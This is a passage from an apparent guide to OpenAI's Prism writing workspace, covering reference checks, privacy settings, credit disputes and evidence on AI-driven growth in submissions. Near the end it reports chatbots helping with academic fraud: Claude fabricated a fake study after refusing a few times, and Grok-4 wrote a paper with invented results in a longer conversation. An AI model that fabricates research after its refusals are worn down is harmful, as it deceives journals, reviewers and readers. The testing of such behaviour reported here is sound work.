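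OpenAI could have reduced this burden by having Prism look up every new entry in Crossref and mark any that didn't match. The link checker that Rao and colleagues built is only 83 lines long. The HKUST librarian showed that Prism could scan a bibliography for errors and typos, but OpenAI's help page doesn't mention an automatic comparison with stored records. Such a check would have spared authors from looking up each entry themselves, though they would still have had to read the sources to see whether they supported the claims.

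### A checking procedure

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole bibliography. If each reference has a 1% chance of being bad and the errors are independent, a paper with 40 references has about a 33% chance of containing at least one bad reference (1 − 0.99^40). At the 0.39% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, the chance would be about 14%. In reality, errors cluster in papers whose authors don't check, so fewer papers are affected than this calculation implies, but each affected paper has more bad references.

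The following steps apply to every reference, starting with those the model added:

1. **Resolve the identifier.** Open the DOI or arXiv number and see what appears. If there is none or it fails, search for the exact title, then look through the journal's contents for that year and volume. A Google Scholar entry isn't enough, because Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. A real article in a small or non-English journal may be hard to find, so ask a librarian before calling it fake.

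2. **Match the title and authors.** Compare the whole author list, the year and the journal with the publisher's page. If anything differs, save the record through Zotero or download the publisher's BibTeX entry, and use it to replace the model's version.

3. **Open the passage.** Find the page, theorem or table that the citation relies on. The abstract may leave out the conditions under which a result holds. If the full text is unavailable, get it through a library or cite something else.

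4. **Confirm the claim.** Put the sentence in the manuscript next to the passage. Check that they concern the same population, quantity and conditions, and that the manuscript doesn't turn a question or a suggestion into a finding.

These steps can't reveal a missing work. To find one, the author can look through the reference lists of the closest papers, check which later papers cite them, and ask a colleague in the field.

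Software can help with the first two steps. Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, from wrong DOIs to works they couldn't verify.

| Tool | Problem references found, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
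| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. In a 40-reference paper with one bad entry, it would probably find that entry and raise about 20 false alarms. Some of the errors came from extracting references from PDFs. A Prism user can avoid these by exporting the project and giving RefChecker or CheckIfExist the BibTeX file instead. Flagged references are worth opening to check, and unflagged ones still need steps three and four.

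## Working with co-authors and protecting unpublished work

Prism lets any number of people edit and comment on the same copy of a paper at the same time, so co-authors can divide the work of checking references. In its launch post, OpenAI presented this as a way to spend less time merging versions by hand.

A shared link only lets people view the paper, according to OpenAI's help page from around May 2026. To let someone edit, an author has to add them as a collaborator, and they need a Prism account. New collaborators must log in with the email address that received the invitation. The project should then appear in their list, even if the invitation went to spam.

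OpenAI labels the link "anyone can view", so it is best used only for drafts that the authors wouldn't mind strangers reading. Prism has a version history, which may help if a co-author deletes the wrong section. But Prism had saving failures after launch, so it is still wise to download a ZIP copy before any large change.

### Working without Git

The biggest feature missing from Prism in May was support for Git, a program that saves versions of a folder when an author tells it to and records who changed what. Authors can work on separate copies, and Git then combines their changes. If one author rewrites line 40 and another rewrites line 200, Git keeps both edits, but if both rewrite line 40, it marks the conflict for them to resolve.

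OpenAI called Git support a high priority but had not yet added it, so a group couldn't sync a Prism paper with a copy on GitHub or its university's server. Prism also didn't support Zotero group libraries yet.

An author who wants to work offline has to download the project as a ZIP, edit the files and send them back. Dragging the new ZIP into the project list creates a second project, so someone has to copy the changes into the original.

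### When one co-author can't get an account

The lack of Git mattered most to people who couldn't use Prism at all. For example, two university researchers might be writing a paper with an engineer who can't use Prism because she once belonged to a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace. She could perhaps read the draft through a view-only link and email corrections for the others to type in, but if she is supposed to write the methods section, the group needs a different LaTeX editor.

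The rule on past membership doesn't mention ChatGPT Edu, the university plan, so a professor with an Edu account at work could apparently still use Prism through a personal account.

Signing up with a work email address is risky. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to move such an account into the employer's business account after giving notice. The employer's administrator can then see the account's content and restrict access to it. If the account were moved to a Business or Enterprise workspace, the user would presumably also lose the right to use Prism, possibly halfway through a paper.

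The account rules also weakened privacy, because Prism was open only to personal accounts. By default, OpenAI trains its models on content from these accounts but not on content from Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces.

### Promises, settings and plans

Before uploading a manuscript, a research group should find out which protections OpenAI has promised, which the authors have to turn on, and which OpenAI has only considered adding.

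| Question | Answer for Prism users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can OpenAI train models on the text? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Setting |
| Does OpenAI keep records of requests? | Yes, for an unstated period | Current practice |
| Does OpenAI remove personal data that a user deletes? | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Promise |
| Can users rule out human review? | No | Roadmap, no date |
| Can users keep their data in the EU? | No | Roadmap, no date |

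The training setting is the easiest to deal with. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a user can opt out by opening Settings, selecting Data controls and turning off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out covers only new conversations, so the user should do it before the upload. Even then, OpenAI may use an entire conversation for training if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer.

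Codex has another setting, "Include environments", which controls training on additional material from a user's Codex workspace. The main switch doesn't affect it. OpenAI built Codex into Prism in March but hasn't said whether this setting applies to Prism projects, so authors should turn it off as well.

The main switch most likely covers Prism, since people use Prism through their ChatGPT accounts, but this isn't certain. OpenAI told Prism users that they had "full control" over training, but its opt-out instructions give ChatGPT and Codex as examples and don't mention Prism. A group with a sensitive paper should ask OpenAI's support staff to confirm that the switch applies.

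Co-authors also need to coordinate, because the training opt-out applies to an account rather than a paper. If one author has opted out and another hasn't, the other's requests could still send the same pages to OpenAI with training allowed. OpenAI doesn't explain how it handles this in shared projects, so it is safest for everyone to opt out before anyone uploads the draft.

Opting out of training doesn't stop OpenAI from storing the text. Prism keeps logs after each request and doesn't use zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of what users send to a model. OpenAI offers this to some organisations that connect their own software to its models, according to *Introducing data residency in Europe*. Even with zero data retention, Prism would have to store the paper so that co-authors could open it.

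In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to remove personal data within 30 days after a user deletes it, with exceptions for security and legal reasons and for content it has already de-identified for training. An author who forgot to opt out of training therefore can't count on deletion to undo the mistake.

People at OpenAI may also read some of the text. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, the company uses both automated systems and human review to find content that breaks its rules. This doesn't mean staff routinely read physics manuscripts. Prism users asked for a mode in which nobody would store or review their text, but OpenAI had no date for one.

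European users also asked for data residency, meaning storage in a chosen region. OpenAI already offered this to new Enterprise and Edu customers but had only put it on the roadmap for Prism. Prism closes on January 1, so neither feature is likely to arrive.

If a manuscript leaks, users outside Europe can expect little compensation from OpenAI. The company limits its liability to them to $100 or what they paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Because Prism is free, the limit is $100.

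### Two disputes about private mathematics

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This is a Millennium Prize problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize, had not recognised the proof as a solution by mid-September, according to Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. Buckmaster asked whether their private material in Codex had played a role in the proof, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

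OpenAI replied that it had not accessed the pair's data while working on the proof. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Sam Altman said the two approaches appeared different. Buckmaster says he has no evidence that OpenAI used their data, according to Popular AI.

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had a similar complaint. He and a colleague had spent months discussing their work in ChatGPT before OpenAI announced that its model Astra had built the first non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had long looked for. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Astra took the same route as Thom, although most researchers favoured a different one. Thom had turned off training on June 29, but this did not cover his earlier chats. An OpenAI researcher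 told him "that did not happen", but Thom thinks the researcher was denying only that the system had direct access to his chats. He asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial but did not claim to have proof.

These cases don't show that a model learned a proof from anyone's private chats, since a model and a mathematician can arrive at the same approach independently, just as two mathematicians can. But the mathematicians have reason to worry. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists individuals' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex among its possible training data, subject to opt-outs. De-identifying those interactions removes the author's name but not the idea, so it protects a patient's privacy much better than a mathematician's unpublished work.

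### Who owns the results

OpenAI didn't claim ownership of discoveries that people made with Prism. Under its terms of use for individual services, users keep their rights in what they enter and own what the model produces. OpenAI transfers to them any rights it might have in that output.

This settles ownership only between the user and OpenAI. It doesn't determine which co-author deserves credit or whether a university owns a patentable invention. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and the rights it transfers to one user don't cover another user's output. So owning the text of a proof doesn't stop someone else from getting the same proof and publishing it first.

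Statements by OpenAI's executives made some scientists wonder how long these terms would last. Nine days before Prism opened, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, predicted in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that licensing and "IP-based agreements" would let the company share in the value created in fields such as drug discovery. At Davos, she suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", according to The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*.

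Kevin Weil then tried to reassure people in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He wrote that Friar meant possible partnerships with large organisations, which OpenAI wasn't doing yet. He said OpenAI would negotiate any future deal separately with the company involved, so it wouldn't affect individual users.

On February 3, Altman said that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" from the discoveries, but that no such partnerships existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk in April, but neither company responded to a request for comment, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*.

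Weil's explanation is consistent with the terms, which give OpenAI no share of a user's discoveries. OpenAI's *Business terms* also leave ownership of the output with the customer. A royalty would therefore require a separate contract. OpenAI can change its terms, but it promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that significantly harm users. For Prism users, the risk of OpenAI claiming a share of their results was much smaller than the risk of their ideas leaking early.

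### Three manuscripts

For an ordinary mathematics preprint, these protections are probably good enough, since the co-authors plan to make the text public soon. They should all opt out of training. They should also all agree to the upload, because OpenAI requires users to have permission for everything they enter. If other groups are trying to prove the same result, the co-authors can keep the decisive part of the proof on their own computers until the preprint is out, and use Prism for the introduction and bibliography.

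A paper with patient data needs much more care. Prism makes a project's files available to the model, so if the project includes a spreadsheet with one row per patient, even a request to shorten the introduction could expose it. Deleting the names may not be enough, because an entry for a 91-year-old with a rare disease at a named hospital can still identify the patient.

Opting out of training doesn't fix this, because OpenAI would still receive and store the records. In the United States, privacy law generally requires a hospital to sign a special contract with a company before sending it identifiable patient records, and the consumer terms aren't such a contract. European law also gives health data extra protection. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

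Identifiable patient data should therefore stay out of Prism. Prism isn't part of ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product whose content OpenAI doesn't use for training by default. Averages and other summary results can go into Prism if the study's ethics approval and data agreements allow it. Authors should put only the files needed for the paper in the project, and check the figures and captions for dates, faces and record numbers.

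A manuscript received for confidential peer review shouldn't go into Prism without the editor's permission. It belongs to other people, who gave it to the journal in confidence. A reviewer who uploads it without permission is also telling OpenAI that he has the necessary permissions when he doesn't. Privacy settings don't help, because sharing the file is itself the breach. Uploading is tempting because the Paper Review skill produces the kind of feedback a reviewer has to write.

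In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them, citing confidentiality. Journals set their own rules and revise them often, so a reviewer who wants help from a model should read the current policy and ask the editor before uploading anything. This applies even to a draft review, which may describe unpublished results.

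## Whether easier writing floods journals with weak papers

Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, used Prism to generate a complete scientific paper in 54 seconds about an experiment he had never performed. *Nature* reported the test, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *54 Seconds to a Scientific Paper*. Wimmer made the fake deliberately, and one demonstration doesn't show whether reviewers would have accepted it. But a reviewer needs far longer than 54 seconds to read and reject such a paper, which worries Prism's critics.

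When Prism launched, Edwards reported in Ars Technica on fears of "AI slop", the critics' term for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. In October, when arXiv began to limit how often people can submit, the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) wrote that AI "makes it very easy for authors to flood the arXiv with boilerplate papers".

The argument has five premises:

1. The time it takes to write papers limits how many appear.
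2. Cutting that time adds more weak papers than good ones.
3. Editors and reviewers have treated polished writing as a sign of quality, and AI makes that sign useless.
4. Reviewers can't keep up with the extra papers.
5. Prism adds to the damage that ordinary chatbots could already do.

### How much writing time limits output

arXiv's staff accept the first premise. In the past there was a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, writes Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and AI has put that limit in doubt.

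*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. It covers about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, including about 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN and 221,000 from bioRxiv.

To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They used the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites to estimate whether a model had helped with a later abstract. They counted an author as an AI user from the month of the first abstract that passed a threshold. Then they compared the author's monthly output before and after that month with the output of similar authors whose abstracts had never passed it. They left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort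 the result.

AI users' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to non-users. Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim that AI caused the whole increase. Their detector analyzes only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used a model, and misses heavily edited AI text. People also choose when to start using AI. A researcher with three finished projects to write up has a good reason to try ChatGPT and would have posted more papers that year anyway.

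Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific problem, which is that an author's output can appear to rise after their first flagged paper even when nothing has changed. Suppose a detector flags one in five papers at random, and an author posts one paper a month on average, with ordinary random variation. By definition, the month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers. Months with fewer papers are more likely to have none flagged, so the author averages only 0.8 papers in that month. Later months return to the usual average of one, so output appears to jump by 25%.

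They then reran the analysis with flags that couldn't reveal AI use. When they treated the words "data", "paper" and "find" as signs of a model, output appeared to rise by about 45%, compared with 43% using their copy of the real detector. The detector produced an apparent rise of 12% even in the years before ChatGPT.

In August, the original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They agreed that the distortion was real but argued that the critics had exaggerated it. The distortion grows with the share of papers a detector flags, and the fake detectors had flagged a different share from the real one. When they set random flags to the same rate, the real detector still showed 13% to 20% more growth, depending on the threshold. Authors flagged in 2023 also posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in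 early 2022, but that comparison has no control group, so it would include any general growth in posting. The most cautious design, which included future AI users in the control group, gave about 7%.

The original figures of 36% to 60% are therefore probably too high, and 7% to 25% is a better estimate of the increase associated with using the models of 2023 and 2024. Even these lower figures don't establish that AI caused the increase. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, describes another study in which AI users were 15% more productive in 2023 and 36% more productive in 2024, but that study also inferred AI use from the text.

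*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, by Imperial College London physicist Contaldi (2026), counts arXiv submissions instead of using detectors. Submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, about the historical rate. ChatGPT could write fluent prose for most of that time, yet it had no visible effect on the number of papers. This is compatible with a small gain in output for each user. If a fifth of authors wrote 15% more, the total would rise by only 3%, and a gradual rise of that size would be indistinguishable from the trend.

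Contaldi dates the jump in submissions to between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after the release of AI agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend, and mathematics submissions were 27% above theirs. arXiv received 3,945 mathematics papers not also listed under computer science in September 2025, and 8,203 in September 2026.

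The most useful part of his analysis is the comparison between fields. Theoretical particle physics grew by 21.6% in the first nine months of 2026, up from 4.3% in the same months a year earlier, while growth in experimental particle physics slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. Both groups write papers, but a theorist can do a whole project at a desk, while an experimentalist has to wait for the experiment to run. If writing had been the main obstacle, both fields should have sped up, and they should have done so in 2023.

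So writing time probably limits output a little, and research time limits it much more. Agents cut both for Contaldi's own paper. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, and he intervened about 60 times. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. The evidence for the link to agents is the timing and the pattern across fields, so another change that affected theoretical subjects in early 2026 could also explain it, although Contaldi knows of none.

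### Which papers cheaper writing adds

Weak papers can be expected to gain more, because faster writing saves the largest share of work on papers that involve little else. In an invented example, a field study takes 50 weeks of research and four weeks of writing, so a tool that halves the writing time saves about 4% of the work. For an opinion piece that takes one week of reading and four weeks of writing, the same tool saves 40%. A fake like Wimmer's has no research behind it, so the tool removes nearly all of the work.

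arXiv has described just this pattern. In 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had accepted them first. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes its explanation that AI had made papers fast and easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results".

Measurements of AI text on arXiv fit this explanation. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates the share of AI-generated text in computer science papers and separately counts the papers that the commercial detector Pangram identifies as AI-written.

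| Computer science papers on arXiv | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review papers, estimated share of AI text | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, estimated share of AI text | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Review papers that Pangram flagged | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers that Pangram flagged | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show a steep rise in AI text and more of it in reviews. Their estimates differ, especially for reviews, so neither gives the exact share of papers that AI writes. Neither measures quality, since a careful scientist may have a model rewrite a good paper.

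Few authors seem to have AI write their entire paper. Pangram also scanned 19,490 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR for its 2026 meeting. According to daily.dev, it judged 1% of them, or roughly 200 papers, to be entirely AI-generated and found that about another 9% were more than half AI text.

Fraudulent submissions are also increasing, according to Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council. He said AI had generated a large fraction of them, Jones (2026) reported, though her summary includes no figures from him. He was explaining a new rule for first-time authors, which he said was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

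Inexperienced authors account for part of the growth. According to ICLR, machine-learning conferences have found that much of the recent rise comes from papers with no author qualified to review. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on its list of reviewers. But a paper by inexperienced authors isn't necessarily weak, since good researchers start out inexperienced too.

Most of the growth in mathematics comes from more people writing papers, rather than from a few people mass-producing them. Contaldi compared the author lists for September 2025 and September 2026. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which accounts for about two-thirds of the growth. Higher output per author accounts for 18%, and smaller teams account for the rest. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. The number of people with more than five papers in the month rose from 3 to 53,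 but most authors had only one or two.

A critic could attribute these figures to thousands of amateurs with chatbots, and a supporter to thousands of mathematicians who finally finished something. Avasthi (2026) sides with the supporters on faster research in general. She argues that work done with AI tools is "still human science" because people choose the questions and judge the results, and she objects to arXiv limiting the flow of science to what its volunteers have time to handle. Her argument works well for people who do judge the results, but it doesn't cover an author who uploads whatever the model produced.

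The models had also become very good at mathematics by September 2026, so some of the additional papers surely contain new and correct theorems. Contaldi leaves it to mathematicians to find out how many. Grading a random sample of a few hundred papers from each September, without telling the graders the year, would provide much of the answer. The second premise is convincing for literature reviews, opinion pieces and fakes, but it remains unproven for mathematics until someone does this.

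### When polish stops meaning anything

An editor with 50 submissions can't read them all closely. Clear, confident prose used to help the editor decide which to look at first, because it suggested that the authors knew their subject and had taken care. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears* likewise says that fake papers are often obvious because they lack polish, and predicts that Prism will remove this warning sign.

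AI could make polished writing a weaker sign of a good paper, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 papers are good and, before AI, 80% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones are polished. That gives 400 good and 150 weak polished papers, so a polished paper has a 73% chance of being good (400/550). If AI raises the polished shares to 90% and 85%, that chance falls to 51% (450/875).

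| | Polished papers | Chance that a polished paper is good | Unpolished papers | Chance that an unpolished paper is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 550 | 73% | 450 | 22% |
| With AI | 875 | 51% | 125 | 40% |

An editor who picked papers at random would be right 50% of the time, so 51% is barely better. Rough prose is still a bad sign in this example, but only 125 papers have it, and 50 of those are good. No paper has become worse, but the editor has to read more of them to find out which are good.

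The *Science* study provides evidence of this change. Kusumegi and colleagues measured each text's complexity with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. For preprints posted since 2023, they used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This held on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The researchers also found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers had given to 7,243 submissions to ICLR's 2024 meeting, including the rejected ones.

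The reversal is stronger than the effect in the invented example, where polish only stops being informative. One possible explanation is that authors with little to report let the model write more of the text, and models tend to use long words. Another is that reviewers had learned to recognise AI prose by 2024 and marked it down, in which case the lower scores partly reflect their taste. The study can't separate these explanations. Long words and sentences also aren't the same as good writing, and publication within 18 months is a crude measure of quality, particularly for papers posted in the last few months. But the result held when the researchers controlled for month and field, and they found the same pattern with promotional language.

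### Authors who write in a second language

The quality of a paper's prose was never a fair test of its science, because it could make a native English speaker with dull results look better than a chemist with excellent results and poor English. If AI makes everyone's prose acceptable, editors can no longer use bad writing to screen papers quickly, but some good researchers will no longer be unfairly judged by their English.

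To see who benefits, Kusumegi and colleagues estimated authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions, which is a rough method. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 37.7% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN after they started using AI. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases were 23.7%, 40.0% and 46.2%.

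The difference makes sense, since people who write slowly in English have more time to save. However, the distortion that Renault and colleagues found also affects these figures, and it grows with the share of papers flagged. If second-language authors used AI for more of their papers, the detector would have flagged more of them and exaggerated these authors' gains more. I still expect the advantage to be real, but its size is uncertain because the August reply gives only overall estimates.

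This advantage could easily be lost. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge by the prose may fall back on the authors' reputations and universities. A researcher at a little-known university would then write perfect English and still not get a careful reading. To avoid this, journals would have to give reviewers the time they now lack to check methods and data.

### More papers than reviewers can read

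Three sources document the growth in submissions to large machine-learning conferences. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives the figures for NeurIPS, which received only 9,122 papers in 2021. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) gives those for ICML and for ICLR in 2025, and Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives the 2026 figure for ICLR.

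| Venue | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 96% in two years |
| NeurIPS | 21,575 (2025) | 30,709 (2026) | 42% in one year |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,371 (2026) | 101% in one year |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | nearly 20,000 (2026) | about 70% in one year |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect ICLR's next meeting to draw more than 60,000 submissions. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October despite its new author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

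AI writing tools are only one reason for this, and for the conferences they may not be the main one, because research on AI was growing quickly anyway. arXiv's main AI category grew by 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, and Contaldi found no additional jump there when agents arrived. The conference figures show that reviewers have too much to read, but they are poor evidence that easier writing is to blame. The surge in mathematics is much better evidence of that.

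Whatever the cause, reviewing and screening submissions takes a lot of work. NeurIPS gives each paper about three reviews. If a proper review takes two hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, the 2026 conference needed 184,000 hours of reviewing, or 92 people working full time for a year. About three-quarters of those hours went to papers that the conference rejected. arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but its volunteers screen them, and the September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to Cohen (2026), its director.

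Some reviewers have reacted by having a model write their reviews. After Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of the reviews of his ICLR paper, Pangram scanned all 75,800 of the conference's reviews and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. If Pangram is right, AI wrote a much larger share of the reviews than of the papers. One model could write a paper and another could review it without anyone checking whether the experiment took place.

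In their retrospective, the organisers say that the programme reflected the conference's "established standards" despite the increase in submissions (ICLR, 2026). But they are judging their own work, and they also thank committee members for taking on an unusually large workload, which they can't ask for every year if submissions keep doubling.

Peer review was already inconsistent before ChatGPT. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same sample of papers independently. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Luck already played a large part in decisions on borderline papers, and more submissions and more tired reviewers are unlikely to make those decisions more consistent.

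AI can help reviewers as well as authors. In a randomised study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, feedback from a model made human reviews clearer and easier to act on. The reviewers still made the judgements, unlike in the AI-generated reviews a year later.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a bigger change, in which an AI check would first turn back papers that aren't ready. Researchers who had submitted other papers would then rank short summaries of the rest, and only the top 30% would get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes a little over half as many hours as the current process. It accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% now.

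The simulation assumes that a reader can judge a summary about as reliably as one reviewer judges a full paper. I doubt this, because a model drafts the summaries, and a summary of an experiment that never happened can look excellent. The proposal keeps full reviews for the finalists, which should catch some of these cases. It at least addresses the right problem, the limited capacity for review. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes a comparison between speeding up science with AI and adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the jam. Prism made writing easier for authors, but it offered reviewers only a Paper Review skill that they usually aren't allowed to use on confidential manuscripts.

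### Whether AI narrows research

More papers could also be a problem if they all cover the same topics. Critics often cite *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 41.3 million papers and was published in *Nature* in 2026.

One study examined papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It used a language model trained to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and experts checked a sample. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't.

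Hao and colleagues measured breadth by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They measured how much of the space a random batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other, which suggests that many people were working on popular topics without building on each other's results. The researchers think this is because AI works best where there is plenty of data.

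We can learn very little about Prism from these findings. "AI" here mostly means research methods such as neural networks, so a biologist who trained a network on cell images in 2017 counts as an AI user even if she wrote every word of the paper herself. Having GPT-5.2 write a paper doesn't count unless the abstract mentions it. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, and the researchers call their results on generative AI preliminary. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the narrowing.

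The *Science* study is more relevant to writing and search tools, and it suggests the opposite. After authors started using AI, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and slightly less famous. These figures depend on the same disputed way of dating AI use. But Kusumegi and colleagues also compared arXiv visitors from Bing and Google after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Visitors from Bing opened 26.3% more books, as well as newer and less-cited papers. So AI search can broaden what people read, even if models fabricate some of the references they add.

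### What Prism itself added

People could fake papers long before Prism. Information Today's *OpenAI introduced Prism, a free, AI-native workspace for scientists* noted at the launch that scientists were already using chatbots to draft articles and make diagrams. In *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia describes trying to get Claude Opus 4.6 to fabricate an absurd but convincing study, which it did after refusing a few times.

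Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of how chatbots respond to requests for help with academic fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the testers asked only once, but the results differed in longer conversations. Grok-4 resisted some requests at first but in one case wrote a machine-learning paper with invented results.

Prism removed the work of turning a chatbot's answer into a finished PDF. Someone faking a paper in ChatGPT still had to copy the text into an editor, add a bibliography and fix the LaTeX errors, which might take a practised user half an hour. That adds little to the months an honest author spends on a paper, but it comes to ten hours for someone who wants to submit 20 fakes, so the fifth premise is at least plausible for fraud. But coding agents can also write and compile a LaTeX project, and Prism was never the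 only way to save that time.

At first, the timing suggests that Prism may have contributed to the jump in submissions. Prism opened on January 27, within the period in which Contaldi places the jump. Submissions grew most in mathematics, and mathematicians mostly write in LaTeX. The break in the mathematics trend came in March or April, shortly after OpenAI built Codex into Prism on March 4.

Prism doesn't easily explain other details. The share of single-author papers began to rise around September 2025 in mathematics and around December in condensed matter physics, so Prism, released in January, can't have caused either change. Annual growth in mathematics also kept rising long after the launch, from 46% in July to 108% in September. Contaldi, who doesn't mention Prism, offers an explanation that accounts for more of the pattern, which is that agents in general had become able to work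 through a research problem to the end.

None of these studies measures Prism's contribution. The data in the *Science* study end a year and a half before Prism opened, and counts of arXiv papers don't show which editor the authors used. Wimmer measured how fast one person could make one fake, but not how many people did so.

OpenAI is in the best position to find out. With users' permission, it could match Prism projects to papers posted on arXiv and compare each author's output before and after their first project. The comparison would need a fixed starting date, such as the day the account was opened, to avoid the mistake that Renault and colleagues found. It would also need a control group, because people who try a new writing tool probably already have a paper to write, and would have posted it without Prism.

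Prism excluded past members of company workspaces whether or not they had a paper to write, so they could serve as a comparison group. If Prism increased output, researchers with access should have begun to produce more papers than similar researchers without it. People with a company workspace are more likely to work in industry, so the comparison would have to be between people in the same field with similar publication records.

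The shutdown on January 1 will allow another test. Most users will presumably move to Overleaf or a coding agent. If their output doesn't fall relative to that of similar authors who never used Prism, then Prism added little to what was already available. To find out whether the papers were weak, reviewers would also have to grade a random sample from both groups, without knowing who had used Prism, and check that the experiments happened.

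## Submitting a paper written with AI: disclosure, limits and penalties

The same paper may need a statement on AI use at one conference but not at another. Over the past year, journals, conferences and preprint servers have rewritten their rules, partly to cope with a rise in submissions. Authors who use Prism should therefore check the current rules where they plan to submit.

### Finding the current rule

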